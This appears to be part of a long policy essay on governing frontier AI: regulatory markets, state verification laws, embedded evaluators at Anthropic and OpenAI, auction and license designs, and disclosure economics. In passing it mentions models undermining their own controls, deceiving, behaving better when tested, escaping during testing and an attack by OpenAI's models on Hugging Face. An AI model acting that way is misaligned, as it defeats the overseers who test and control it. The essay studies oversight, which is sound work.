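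Weil argues that regulation would hold back innovation at least as much as liability for the same reduction in risk, because officials know less than labs about which precautions are worth taking. This advantage of liability is clearest for harms that a company can pay for, because a court only has to measure what happened. For a catastrophe that no company could pay for, a jury, an insurer or a regulator has to estimate the danger, and the labs employ most of the people who know enough to do so.

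## The case for competing private regulators and independent checkers

Because the labs employ most of the experts on AI risk, some researchers want governments to license private organizations that would hire such experts and oversee the labs. Legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed an influential version in *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023).

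### How a regulatory market works

In a *regulatory market*, the government sets outcomes and licenses competing private bodies to oversee firms. Hadfield and Clark's version has four steps:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, without saying how to achieve it.
2. It licenses several private regulators whose methods look good enough to achieve that outcome.
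3. Every AI company that the law covers must buy oversight from one of them. The company can compare regulators on cost and service, and it can switch.
4. The government monitors the results and revokes the license of a regulator whose clients miss the target.

Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, argue for involving both public and private bodies. Officials lack the technical knowledge to turn a demand such as "make AI safe" into workable tests, and AI changes faster than they can write rules. Companies have the knowledge, but nobody elected them to decide which risks the public should accept. A regulatory market leaves that decision to the government and gives the technical work to private experts. Freedman runs Fathom, an organization that promotes such a system.

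The two point to FINRA, a private body that regulates thousands of American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. They also mention ICANN, which took on managing internet names under authority from the US government. Both examples suggest that private regulators can do technical work well with government backing. They are weaker evidence for competition, because brokers generally can't leave FINRA for a rival, and ICANN has no rival.

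### Shopping for the mildest regulator

Competition gives private regulators a reason to develop cheaper and better tests, but it also lets a company pick the regulator that demands the least. The lab in the earlier example gained 6 by releasing a model before it had finished testing, so it would pay up to 6 more for a regulator that allowed this.

Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of losing their licenses to keep private regulators strict. Suppose a regulator makes $10 million a year from each client, and its license is worth $100 million in future profits. If being lenient would win it one more client, leniency pays unless it raises the yearly chance of losing the license by more than 10 percentage points. The threat could easily be strong enough for common harms, such as bad legal advice from chatbots, because complaints would soon show which regulator was careless. But if leniency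 raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, the regulator risks only an extra 0.9% of $100 million, or $0.9 million, to earn $10 million. Like a judgment-proof firm, it can't lose more than it is worth. For rare disasters, the government would have to inspect the regulators' work instead of waiting for results.

The small number of frontier labs makes this harder. If five labs bought oversight from three regulators, losing one client would cost the average regulator 60% of its revenue. A regulator with thousands of clients, such as businesses that use AI to screen job applicants, could afford to lose a few by being strict.

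### Certification in exchange for legal protection

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary system in which a government commission would license private bodies. Each body would publish safety and security standards and audit its client developers once a year. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. Victims could still sue if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if one of its own models escaped during testing and harmed them.

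Ball compares AI to the telephone network, since people who lose money to phone fraud can't sue the phone company. He expects competition to keep compliance costs down and produce specialized regulators, such as ones for open-weight models. He wants these regulators to oversee the whole company, including its internal use of AI, because models change too often for rules about a particular model to last.

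To deter companies from shopping for lenient regulators, he proposes that if the commission revokes a private regulator's license for negligence, every company that the regulator certified loses its legal protection. This gives a careful company a reason to avoid a regulator that also certifies careless ones. It is a better safeguard than threatening the regulator alone, because the labs have much more to lose than the regulator does. But the threat becomes less credible as a regulator grows. If one regulator certified four of the five leading labs, revoking its license would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, and officials might hesitate to do it.

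The legal protection also gives up some of the benefit of liability. Suppose all 36 of the harm to other people in the example came from customers' misuse, and liability had made the lab pay for it. Once certified, the lab would again gain 6 by releasing early, and only its certifier could stop it. Ball suggests that the protection could cover only incidents below some size, such as $500 million in property damage. Liability would then still give labs a reason to prevent larger accidents, although a lab can't pay for the very largest.

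Fathom's independent verification organizations would have a narrower job. As Hadfield and Freedman describe them, the government would define outcomes in areas such as biological risk, child safety and AI systems that copy themselves. Competing organizations would show how they planned to test for those outcomes, and the licensed ones would design and run the tests. A developer that submitted to verification would have a stronger position in court. Insurers might also charge it less, and large buyers might insist on verification.

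| | Hadfield and Clark | Ball | Fathom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Every company the law covers | Companies that opt in | Companies that opt in, unless a law or a buyer requires it |
| Who sets the goals | The government | Each private body, through its own standards | The government |
| What the company gains | Compliance with the law | Protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse | A stronger defense in court |
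| When a private body loses its license | Its clients miss the required outcomes | It has been negligent, for example by ignoring violations | Its plan proves misleading, it loses its independence or its methods become obsolete |

Under an Ohio bill's version of the stronger defense, courts would presume that a verified developer had taken reasonable care, but a victim could still prove otherwise. This is safer for the public than Ball's full protection, because a badly run verification wouldn't end the case. It also gives developers less reason to seek verification.

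### Laws on verification so far

Several states have passed laws on independent verification, but none has created a complete regulatory market. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys the laws as of October 2026 and is the basis for the table. All four researchers belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have an interest in a larger role for evaluators.

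| Law | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | Orders a study of whether verification organizations would be useful |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Sets up a pilot with up to five organizations, whose approval can support a company in civil cases |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit for catastrophic risk every year from 2028 |
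| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Lets the state approve verification organizations, but doesn't require any company to use one |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Would create a voluntary license for verification organizations |

Illinois has created demand for independent checkers but hasn't named an authority to approve them, while California has created an approval process without creating demand for checkers. Federal law does neither, although two of the three major bills in Congress would rely on such checkers.

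Yearly audits may also be too infrequent. Kalkar and colleagues say that leading labs average about two months between model releases, and they want each finding to apply only to the version tested. A yearly audit that examined only the current model would miss about five of every six releases.

### The failure of credit ratings

The best-known failure of private checkers happened before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid credit rating agencies to judge how risky their securities were. If one agency refused a security the top rating, AAA, the bank could take it to another. Agencies gave AAA ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, investors relied on those ratings, and the securities lost their value when the housing market collapsed. Kalkar and colleagues see the same danger in AI, because labs mostly choose their own evaluators and often pay them.

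Shopping among evaluators can distort results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose each of three evaluators has a one-in-five chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, and their mistakes are independent. A lab that can consult all three and publish only the best result will get a pass for an unsafe model 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% of the time. Requiring labs to disclose every evaluation they commission would help, but wouldn't stop evaluators from softening their findings to win repeat business.

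The strongest evidence on remedies comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. The auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher.

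The researchers changed the rules for a random group of factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

The experiment tested the remedies together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. The back-checks worked partly because two inspectors who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers. AI evaluators so far have few tests that reliable. Kalkar and colleagues want research bodies to test the evaluation methods themselves, and they would let an evaluator report that no reliable method exists for a given question.

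One proposal is to fund independent evaluators through a compulsory fee on AI companies. An independent administrator would collect the money, choose a qualified evaluator for each job and pay the evaluator for completing agreed stages of the work, regardless of its findings. Companies could object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest but couldn't pick a replacement.

The American precedents support only parts of this plan. Public companies pay compulsory fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work, but each company still chooses and pays its own auditor. Drug companies pay fees that fund safety reviews, but a government agency does the reviewing. Assigning checkers has good experimental support but a poor political record in the credit rating industry, whose failure made the case for it. In 2010, the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating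 agencies to some securities. The final law ordered a study instead, and issuers still choose who rates them.

### Access, competence and liability

An independent evaluator can still fail if the company controls the evidence. Kalkar and colleagues cite the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, which relied on an outside developer for data about its own software. When the state's auditor asked for that data, the agency couldn't provide it completely or on time, which delayed later audits.

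To prevent this, each evaluator would write a plan before testing that listed the evidence it needed. An outside arbitrator would settle disputes with legally binding rulings. If the evaluator still couldn't get enough information, it would report "insufficient evidence" instead of a pass, so a company couldn't improve its result by withholding documents. These rules are sensible, but a company could use arbitration to delay an evaluation until the model was out of date.

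Competence is a problem partly because the field is small. Many evaluators have worked with lab staff, share friends with them and think about AI risk in similar ways. Kalkar and colleagues would license evaluators for specific kinds of work, so an expert on classroom tutors wouldn't automatically qualify to assess cyberattacks. They would also slip test cases into evaluators' routine work without telling them, as forensic laboratories sometimes do with their analysts. Evaluators couldn't own shares in a company they assessed or sell it advice on fixing the problems they found.

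The researchers say less about what happens when an evaluator is wrong. They would make the evaluator redo poor work at its own expense and let regulators suspend or remove it. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would have protected verification organizations from lawsuits except in cases of willful misconduct. Some protection makes sense, since a lab could otherwise threaten to sue over a critical report. But protection this broad would also cover a careless evaluator that approved a dangerous model, and people harmed by the model would have no claim against the evaluator.

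### Evaluators inside the labs

While legislators debate these designs, labs have begun to let outsiders work in their offices. Previously, evaluators tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because labs use models internally long before release, and much of the risk depends on how well they monitor that use. The problem behind an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, arose much earlier in development, so tests of the finished model couldn't have caught it. Apollo, a safety lab, was itself preparing to become an *embedded evaluator*, which works inside an AI developer with access comparable to an employee's.

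Anthropic announced in October that it had given such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions.

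The first major report showed how much this power to redact matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before late 2025. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions would keep other developers from using the information to speed up their own work. METR had the right to tell readers how much its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

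Redactions had mattered much less earlier in the year, when METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Commercial secrecy may therefore be a bigger obstacle when evaluators study the speed of research, which outsiders would need to know to enforce a limit on it.

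Even with the redactions, the public learned something from METR's access. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report called it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

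METR had also criticized Anthropic before getting this level of access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence but called Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. The company had relied on a staff survey with too few participants and counted a missing answer as a "no".

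In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo can publicly explain the limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behavior such as deception.

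Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise.

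### How the labs' arrangements compare

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to the conditions that Kalkar and colleagues set for access, and OpenAI's is clearly weaker. In both cases, no public authority receives the full report. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, an oversight body would see everything, including confidential evidence withheld from the public, so a company could keep secrets from its rivals without keeping them from the government.

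METR does fairly well on financial independence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although it received free use of the company's models. Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is much closer to a bank paying the agency that rates it. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that Accenture already uses Anthropic's coding tool more widely than any other customer. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better but isn't available yet. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

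Independence is harder to judge. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because some METR staff have close social ties to lab employees and METR shares a research center with some of them. METR disclosed both facts itself. Its criticism in May and November suggests that these ties haven't made it timid, but the public can't tell what a less friendly evaluator would have found. Each lab also chose its own evaluators, the practice that the Gujarat experiment removed.

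The assessors have the right expertise but few people. METR's November assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. That was enough to study one question in depth, but not to oversee a whole company.

The biggest difference from a regulatory market is that these evaluators have no legal power. SE Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. In Hadfield and Clark's system, a licensed regulator could penalize a company for breaking its rules, and the law would require a company that dismissed its regulator to hire another. When METR judged that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold, it could only publish that opinion and leave the response to Anthropic.

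## Regulatory mechanisms that make safety the profitable choice

A regulator with the legal power that METR lacks would still have to decide what to require. The usual rule is a fixed safety standard, and a company can release a model only if it meets that standard. Suppose meeting the standard costs a company $50 million, and releasing the model is worth $60 million to it. The company spends exactly $50 million, because spending more on safety would earn it nothing. A company that faces the same cost but values release at only $46 million doesn't submit a model.

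### Paying firms to beat the threshold

Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, propose turning approval into a contest. It is a type of *all-pay auction*, in which every bidder pays its bid, including the losers. A firm's bid is the money it spends on making its model safe, which it can't get back if it loses. The contest works as follows:

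1. The regulator announces a safety threshold, a deadline and a reward, such as a tax credit or faster approval.
2. Each firm decides how much to spend on safety and submits its model.
3. The regulator tests the models and rejects any that miss the threshold.
4. It pairs the remaining models at random and rewards the safer one in each pair. Both firms can release their models.

If every firm spent only the minimum, any of them could win the reward by spending slightly more, so bare compliance can't be an equilibrium. In equilibrium, each firm that takes part spends

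$$b = p + vF(v) - \int_0^{v} F(z)\,dz$$

where $p$ is the cost of meeting the threshold, $v$ is what the reward is worth to the firm and $F(v)$ is the share of rivals that value the reward less. Firms that value the reward more spend more, so $F(v)$ is also the firm's chance of winning. The firm therefore adds its expected reward to the minimum, less a part that it keeps as profit.

Suppose the threshold again costs $50 million to meet, and each rival values release and the reward together at between $50 million and $100 million, with every value equally likely. The reward makes up between zero and half of that total. The table shows two firms that value the reward at $20 million and so each have a 55% chance of winning it.

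| | Release is worth $60 million | Release is worth $46 million |
|---|---|---|
| Spending under a plain threshold | $50 million | Stays out |
| Profit under a plain threshold | $10 million | 0 |
| Spending in the auction | $55.5 million | $55.5 million |
| Expected profit in the auction | $15.5 million | $1.5 million |

The auction makes the first firm's model safer and leads the second firm to enter. The figures are approximate because the formula counts as rivals some firms that would lose money by entering.

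In simulations by Bornstein and colleagues, the auction raised participation by up to about 15% and spending on safety by about 20%, compared with a plain threshold. The effect on participation almost disappears at extreme thresholds, because nearly all firms take part when the threshold is very low and nearly none do when it is very high. These results depend on assumptions about how much firms value release and the reward, so they don't show how real companies would behave.

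Spending 20% more may also buy much less than 20% more safety. In an experiment with image classifiers trained to recognize gender, raising the share of training photos from minority groups from 5% to 50% lowered a measure of unequal error rates between racial groups from 22.6 to 9.4. The last five percentage points of that increase lowered it by less than half a point.

The reward can be expensive too. In the example above, firms on average collect rewards worth about twice what they add to their safety spending. Faster approval might cost the government less than a tax credit, and labs in a race would value it highly. It would also make part of what labs gain from being fast depend on safety.

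The auction could also discourage labs from sharing safety research, because a lab that publishes a new safety method helps its rivals beat it to the reward. The model leaves out this effect. If there are only a few labs, they might agree to do the minimum and split the rewards.

### Gaming the test

The auction rewards the firm with the best test score, which may not be the firm with the safest model. Suppose the first firm in the table could get the same score by spending $1 million on training its model to answer the regulator's questions instead of $5.5 million on real safety improvements. It would save $4.5 million and have the same chance of winning. A larger reward would then lead firms to spend more on test preparation, and honest firms would lose to firms that were better at preparing for the test.

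Bornstein and colleagues assume that the regulator and the firms draw their test data from the same source. A firm's own tests are therefore a good guide to the official result, but the firm also knows what to prepare for. They leave evasion to future work, though they mention the possibility that firms could let the regulator query the model or examine its internal parameters, with audits and the threat of legal action to keep the firms honest.

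An unsafe model sometimes passes a test by chance, and a firm can raise the odds by submitting it repeatedly or by shopping among evaluators. Better tests would help, and a regulator can also make it unprofitable for a firm to submit a model it knows is unsafe.

### A license that only compliant firms want

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes making firms bet on their own models. A firm pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a license whose value depends on the model's test results. For example, better results might let the firm charge a higher price. No license can be worth more than the fee, on average, to a firm that breaks the rules, but every compliant firm must have at least one option that is worth more than the fee on average.

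Suppose a regulator requires models to handle more than 90% of dangerous requests correctly. It charges $9 million for a license and tests each model on one randomly chosen request. The license is worth $10 million if the model handles the request correctly and nothing otherwise. A firm whose model is right 95% of the time expects the license to be worth $9.5 million, so it pays the fee, while a firm whose model is right 85% of the time expects $8.5 million and stays out. The regulator doesn't have to know either percentage, because each firm decides using what it knows about its own model.

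With a pass-or-fail test, the fee must be at least the license's maximum value multiplied by the chance that an unsafe model passes. In the earlier example of shopping among evaluators, that is at least 20% of the maximum value if the firm can use only one evaluator, and at least 49% if it can publish the best of three results. Charging the fee for every attempt removes the benefit of trying again, because each attempt costs an unsafe firm at least as much as it can expect to gain.

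A bet on one request is very risky even for a good firm. The regulator can instead adjust the license's value after each test result:

$$\pi = \min\left\{C\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1+\lambda_i(h_i-\tau)\bigr),\; R\right\}$$

$C$ is the fee, $R$ is the maximum value, $h_i$ is the model's score on test $i$, $\tau$ is the required average and $\lambda_i$ is how much the firm chooses to stake on test $i$. With $\tau = 0.9$ and $\lambda_i = 1$, a correct answer (a score of 1) adds 10% to the license's value and a wrong one (a score of 0) removes 90%. Until the license reaches its maximum value, it grows by an average of 5% per test for the firm that is right 95% of the time and shrinks by an average of 5% for the firm that is right 85% of the time. The second firm cannot expect a profit, whatever stakes it chooses.

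The scheme assumes that firms care only about average profit and know how safe their models are. An overconfident founder might enter with an unsafe model, and a careful firm might stay out because it dislikes risk.

### Which rules a license can enforce

Each model produces a probability distribution over test results, and a rule classifies each distribution as compliant or non-compliant. Singh and colleagues prove that a set of licenses can separate the two groups perfectly if and only if the non-compliant distributions form a *credal set*, a closed, convex set of probability distributions. A set is convex if it contains every random mixture of any two of its distributions, and closed if it includes its boundary, so a model exactly on the limit counts as non-compliant.

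The set has to be convex because a license's expected value for a mixture of two models is an average of its values for each. Suppose a rule requires more than 70% accuracy for each of two equally large groups of users. Model A is right 100% of the time for the first group and 70% for the second, and model B is the reverse, so both fail. A firm that sends each query to A or B at random is right 85% of the time for both groups, so it complies. But any license worth more than the fee to this firm would also be worth more than the fee to at least one of two other firms, one using only A and the other only B. The regulator must therefore either let in a failing model or keep out a compliant firm. If it keeps out the firm that mixes A and B, it also keeps out any firm with a single model that is right 85% of the time for both groups, because their test results would look the same.

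Rules about averages, such as a minimum average accuracy, avoid this problem. Rules that require a model to pass every item on a checklist usually don't, and neither do rules about the group that a model serves worst. This is a serious limitation because a safety standard is likely to cover several dangers, such as weapons, cyberattacks and privacy violations.

Singh and colleagues suggest two ways around it. A regulator could treat every mixture of failing models as failing, which would exclude some compliant firms. It could also replace the checklist with a weighted average. In the example, requiring an average above 85% would exclude A and B, but it would also exclude a model that scored 84% for both groups.

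The problem shrinks if the regulator bases the license on many independent answers. Suppose it tests 200 answers from each group, and the license is worth its maximum only if the model gets more than 75% right for both. Model A would pass about 5% of the time, so a fee of 6% of the maximum would keep it out. A model that was right 85% of the time for both groups would almost always pass. Only compliant firms close to the limit would still stay out.

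In the first of three experiments, a simulated firm mixed three prohibited distributions evenly. A regulator that compared the results with each prohibited distribution separately gave the firm a profitable license, while one that also tested for mixtures did not.

The second experiment used photos of landbirds and waterbirds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a model could do well by relying on the background. The regulator wanted to exclude models that used this shortcut. After 300 photos to calibrate the test, the license of a model trained to avoid the shortcut grew to its maximum of 250. A conventionally trained model never recovered the fee of 15. The difference came mainly from hard cases, such as waterbirds on land. But the researchers had defined the prohibited set using a conventionally trained model and a random guesser, so the regulator knew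 in advance what kind of failure to look for.

The third experiment tested a limit on how differently a model treats two groups. The regulator didn't have to describe every unfair model, because firms bet on their own fairness using a formula like the one above. The measure overstated the difference in treatment, so it kept unfair firms out but could also discourage compliant firms near the limit.

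### How a weak standard can lower safety

Even a standard that the regulator can enforce perfectly may backfire if it applies to the wrong firm. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a developer that builds a general model and a specialist that adapts it, for example for medical screening. The developer raises the model's safety to $s_0$, and the specialist then raises it to $s_1$. A safer product earns more, and each firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. If the two firms split the revenue equally, their profits in a simple case are

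$$\text{developer: } \tfrac{1}{2}s_1 - s_0^2 \qquad\qquad \text{specialist: } \tfrac{1}{2}s_1 - (s_1-s_0)^2$$

Without regulation, the developer raises safety to 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25. The product reaches 0.5, and each firm earns 0.1875. Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.4. This looks harmless, because the product is already safer than that, but it changes what the developer can get away with:

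1. If the developer does no safety work, the specialist would like to add only 0.25. The rule forces it to add 0.4.
2. The specialist still earns 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.04, so it stays in business.
3. The developer earns 0.2 without spending anything, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned before, so it stops its safety work.
4. The specialist has no reason to go beyond 0.4, so the product is less safe than it was without the rule.

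In this example, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. Weaker requirements have no effect, and stronger ones raise safety as long as both firms stay in the market. Laufer and colleagues prove that with costs of this form, for any division of revenue that gives both firms a share, some weak requirement on the specialist lowers safety. They also simulated nearly 50,000 cases in which firms invested in both safety and performance. Safety again fell when the requirement was slightly below the unregulated level and applied mainly to the specialist.

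Regulating both firms can avoid this. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25, more than it did without rules. The firms wouldn't reach this outcome on their own, because each pays the full cost of its extra work but gets only half of the extra revenue. The rules assure each firm that the other will do its part. Laufer and colleagues think this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

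Tsoy's model of travel agencies and their AI provider doesn't produce the backfiring effect, mainly because the agencies make up for any cut in the provider's safety work. Laufer and colleagues' specialist, left to itself, adds the same 0.25 whatever the developer does, so any cut by the developer makes the product less safe. Tsoy's agencies can buy more safety training at a constant price until they reach a fixed target. A requirement below that target therefore changes nothing, because the provider could already count on the agencies to fill the gap. Tsoy also attributes the different result to how the model treats competition and bargaining.

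Tsoy's assumption is reasonable for errors that an agency can fix with more training data, such as bad advice about cancellations. Laufer and colleagues' assumption is better for faults that get much harder to correct once the developer has finished the model. A law that covers only the businesses that use AI is therefore riskiest for dangers that those businesses are least able to fix.

### What the regulator has to measure and promise

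All three proposals need a reliable measure of safety. Bornstein and colleagues rank models by a single score, and Laufer and colleagues assume that the regulator can see exactly how safe a product is. Singh and colleagues allow for chance errors in testing, but their licenses still can't guard against dangers that the tests don't cover or models that behave better during tests.

Rare failures are hard to measure even with honest tests. Suppose the limit is one dangerous answer in a million. If the regulator wants a model exactly at this limit to pass no more than 6% of the time, it would have to require about 2.8 million answers without a failure. Automated tests might be able to check that many answers from a chatbot, but they couldn't run that many trials of AI agents that work inside a company for months.

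The regulator also has to keep its promises. Once firms have paid for safety work, a government could save money by withholding the reward. If firms in the auction expect to receive a promised reward only half the time, they increase their safety spending by half as much as they would if the reward were certain.

The regulator's threats must also be credible. Suppose the entry fee is 6% of a license's maximum value. If firms expect the regulator to relent one time in ten and let an unsafe model earn the maximum, an unsafe firm can expect to earn at least 10% of the maximum, so it will pay the fee however accurate the test is.

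Uneven enforcement would also undo the benefit of regulating both firms in a supply chain. If the developer obeyed the rule and reached 0.5 but the specialist could ignore its requirement, the specialist would add only 0.25. The developer would then earn 0.125, less than the 0.1875 it earned without regulation, so it would have good reason to oppose the rules.

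## The case for open disclosure and public argument as discipline

Pressure on a lab can come from regulators, but also from buyers, investors, employees and voters if they know how careful the lab is. According to a classic economic argument, labs might reveal this information voluntarily, because keeping quiet would make them look bad.

### How silence becomes bad news

Suppose four labs have safety scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each can prove its score for free. Buyers know the four scores but not which lab has which, and they pay more for models they think are safer. If all four labs keep quiet, buyers assume that each has the average score of 2.5. But this can't last:

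1. The best lab publishes its 4, because buyers were treating it as a 2.5.
2. The three silent labs now average 2, so the lab with a 3 publishes too.
3. The last two average 1.5, so the lab with a 2 publishes.
4. Only the worst lab is still silent, so buyers know that its score is 1.

Economists call this process *unraveling*. It also rewards better conduct, because a lab that raises its score can then charge more.

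Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed nearly identical versions of the argument around 1980. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) studies a salesman who knows several facts about a product and earns more when he sells more. He can withhold facts but can't lie. In equilibrium, he never gives a report that makes the buyer think less of the product than the full truth would, so her estimate is never too low. But a rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so if they are never too low, they can't be too high either, and she always ends up with the truth.

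### Where unraveling stops

In practice, sellers often stay silent. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, make the reasons for this the first theoretical question in their review. One reason is cost, since safety tests are expensive and publishing the results can give away secrets or help someone sue. Suppose disclosure costs a lab as much as 0.8 points of safety would earn it. The best lab would still publish because it gains 1.5 points, and so would the next, which gains 1. The lab with a score of 2 would gain only 0.5, so it stays silent along with the worst. Buyers' expectations matter too. If buyers already assumed that any silent lab had a score of 1, the lab with a 2 would gain a full point by publishing, which is more than the cost, so it would publish.

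Competition doesn't necessarily increase disclosure. Levin, Peck and Ye (2009), in *Quality Disclosure and Competition*, compare two rival sellers with a cartel and find that the cartel discloses more on average. Both disclose less than would be best for consumers, but more than would maximize the combined gains of consumers and sellers. Those combined gains don't include harm to third parties, so they are a poor guide to how much sellers should disclose about products that endanger other people.

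Silence is also harder to interpret when a lab might have nothing to report. Suppose each lab has an even chance of having measured its score. Buyers who hear nothing can't tell whether the lab got a bad result or never ran the test. In equilibrium, they assume that a silent lab has a score of about 2.2, so a lab that measured a 1 or a 2 can stay silent and be mistaken for one that measured nothing. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* illustrates the problem with Alberto Gonzales, a former US attorney general, whose listeners had to judge both the facts and how much he knew about them. A rule requiring labs to list the tests they had run would prevent this confusion, even if it let them keep the results private.

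Milgrom's result also requires that buyers can check sellers' claims. If a lab with a score of 1 can claim a 4, buyers learn nothing from the claim. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only a few facts, and the salesman reports the most favorable ones. A sensible buyer assumes that everything he left out is no better than the worst fact he mentioned, so she isn't fooled, but she does lose information. If two labs each ran 20 tests and reported their best three, they might look the same even though one had failed most of the other 17.

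People are less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which participants with private information revealed good news to others and hid bad news. Many of the others weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. AI users get plenty of feedback about a chatbot's everyday mistakes but almost none about rare disasters, so labs are most likely to get away with silence about the largest risks.

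### When rivals bring out the truth

A lab's silence matters less if someone else will disclose what it leaves out. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when a decision-maker can rely on verifiable information from people with a stake in the outcome. If she is sophisticated and knows what kind of facts exist and what each party wants, she may not need competition between the parties. If she is unsophisticated, competition generally isn't enough, but it can be when their interests are sufficiently opposed.

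Suppose an official has to decide whether a lab can release a model. The lab wants approval, and a rival lab wants the official to refuse. The lab will mention every fact in the model's favor and the rival every fact against it, so the official doesn't have to guess what either is hiding. But this works only if the rival knows the facts, and the most damaging ones are usually in the lab's private test results. It can also fail when the question is whether to regulate the whole industry, because both labs may want the same answer.

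*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) examines speakers who choose what evidence to produce. It shows that competition can bring out less information than collusion would, but never when each speaker, whatever the others reveal, can alone bring about any more informative outcome that the group could produce. In the earlier example of rival drug companies, each company could do this by releasing an honest AI.

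The condition fails if pieces of evidence are useful only together. Suppose a lab's records and a cloud company's records reveal a dangerous incident only when combined. If one company stays silent, the other can't reveal the incident by disclosing its own records, so both may stay silent in equilibrium, even if both would prefer the truth to come out. An investigator who could demand both sets of records would solve the problem.

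*Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (Wu and Ye, 2021) compared one persuader with two who spoke publicly in turn, and found that the two revealed more in total. This is encouraging, but persuaders in such experiments can produce evidence of their own, which a lab's critics often can't do.

### Goods and ideas

Public argument also has market failures. The economist Ronald Coase (1974), in *The Market for Goods and the Market for Ideas*, noticed that many people trust governments to regulate goods but not speech. He thought they should approach both markets in the same way, and that by economists' usual standards the case for intervention was stronger for ideas. People who spread ideas rarely collect the full value of useful ones or compensate others for the damage from harmful ones. He also didn't think the public was any better at judging economic policies than food.

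Criticism of AI companies, like safety research, is a public good, so it is possible that nobody will pay to check a lab's claims even when a correction would be worth far more than it cost.

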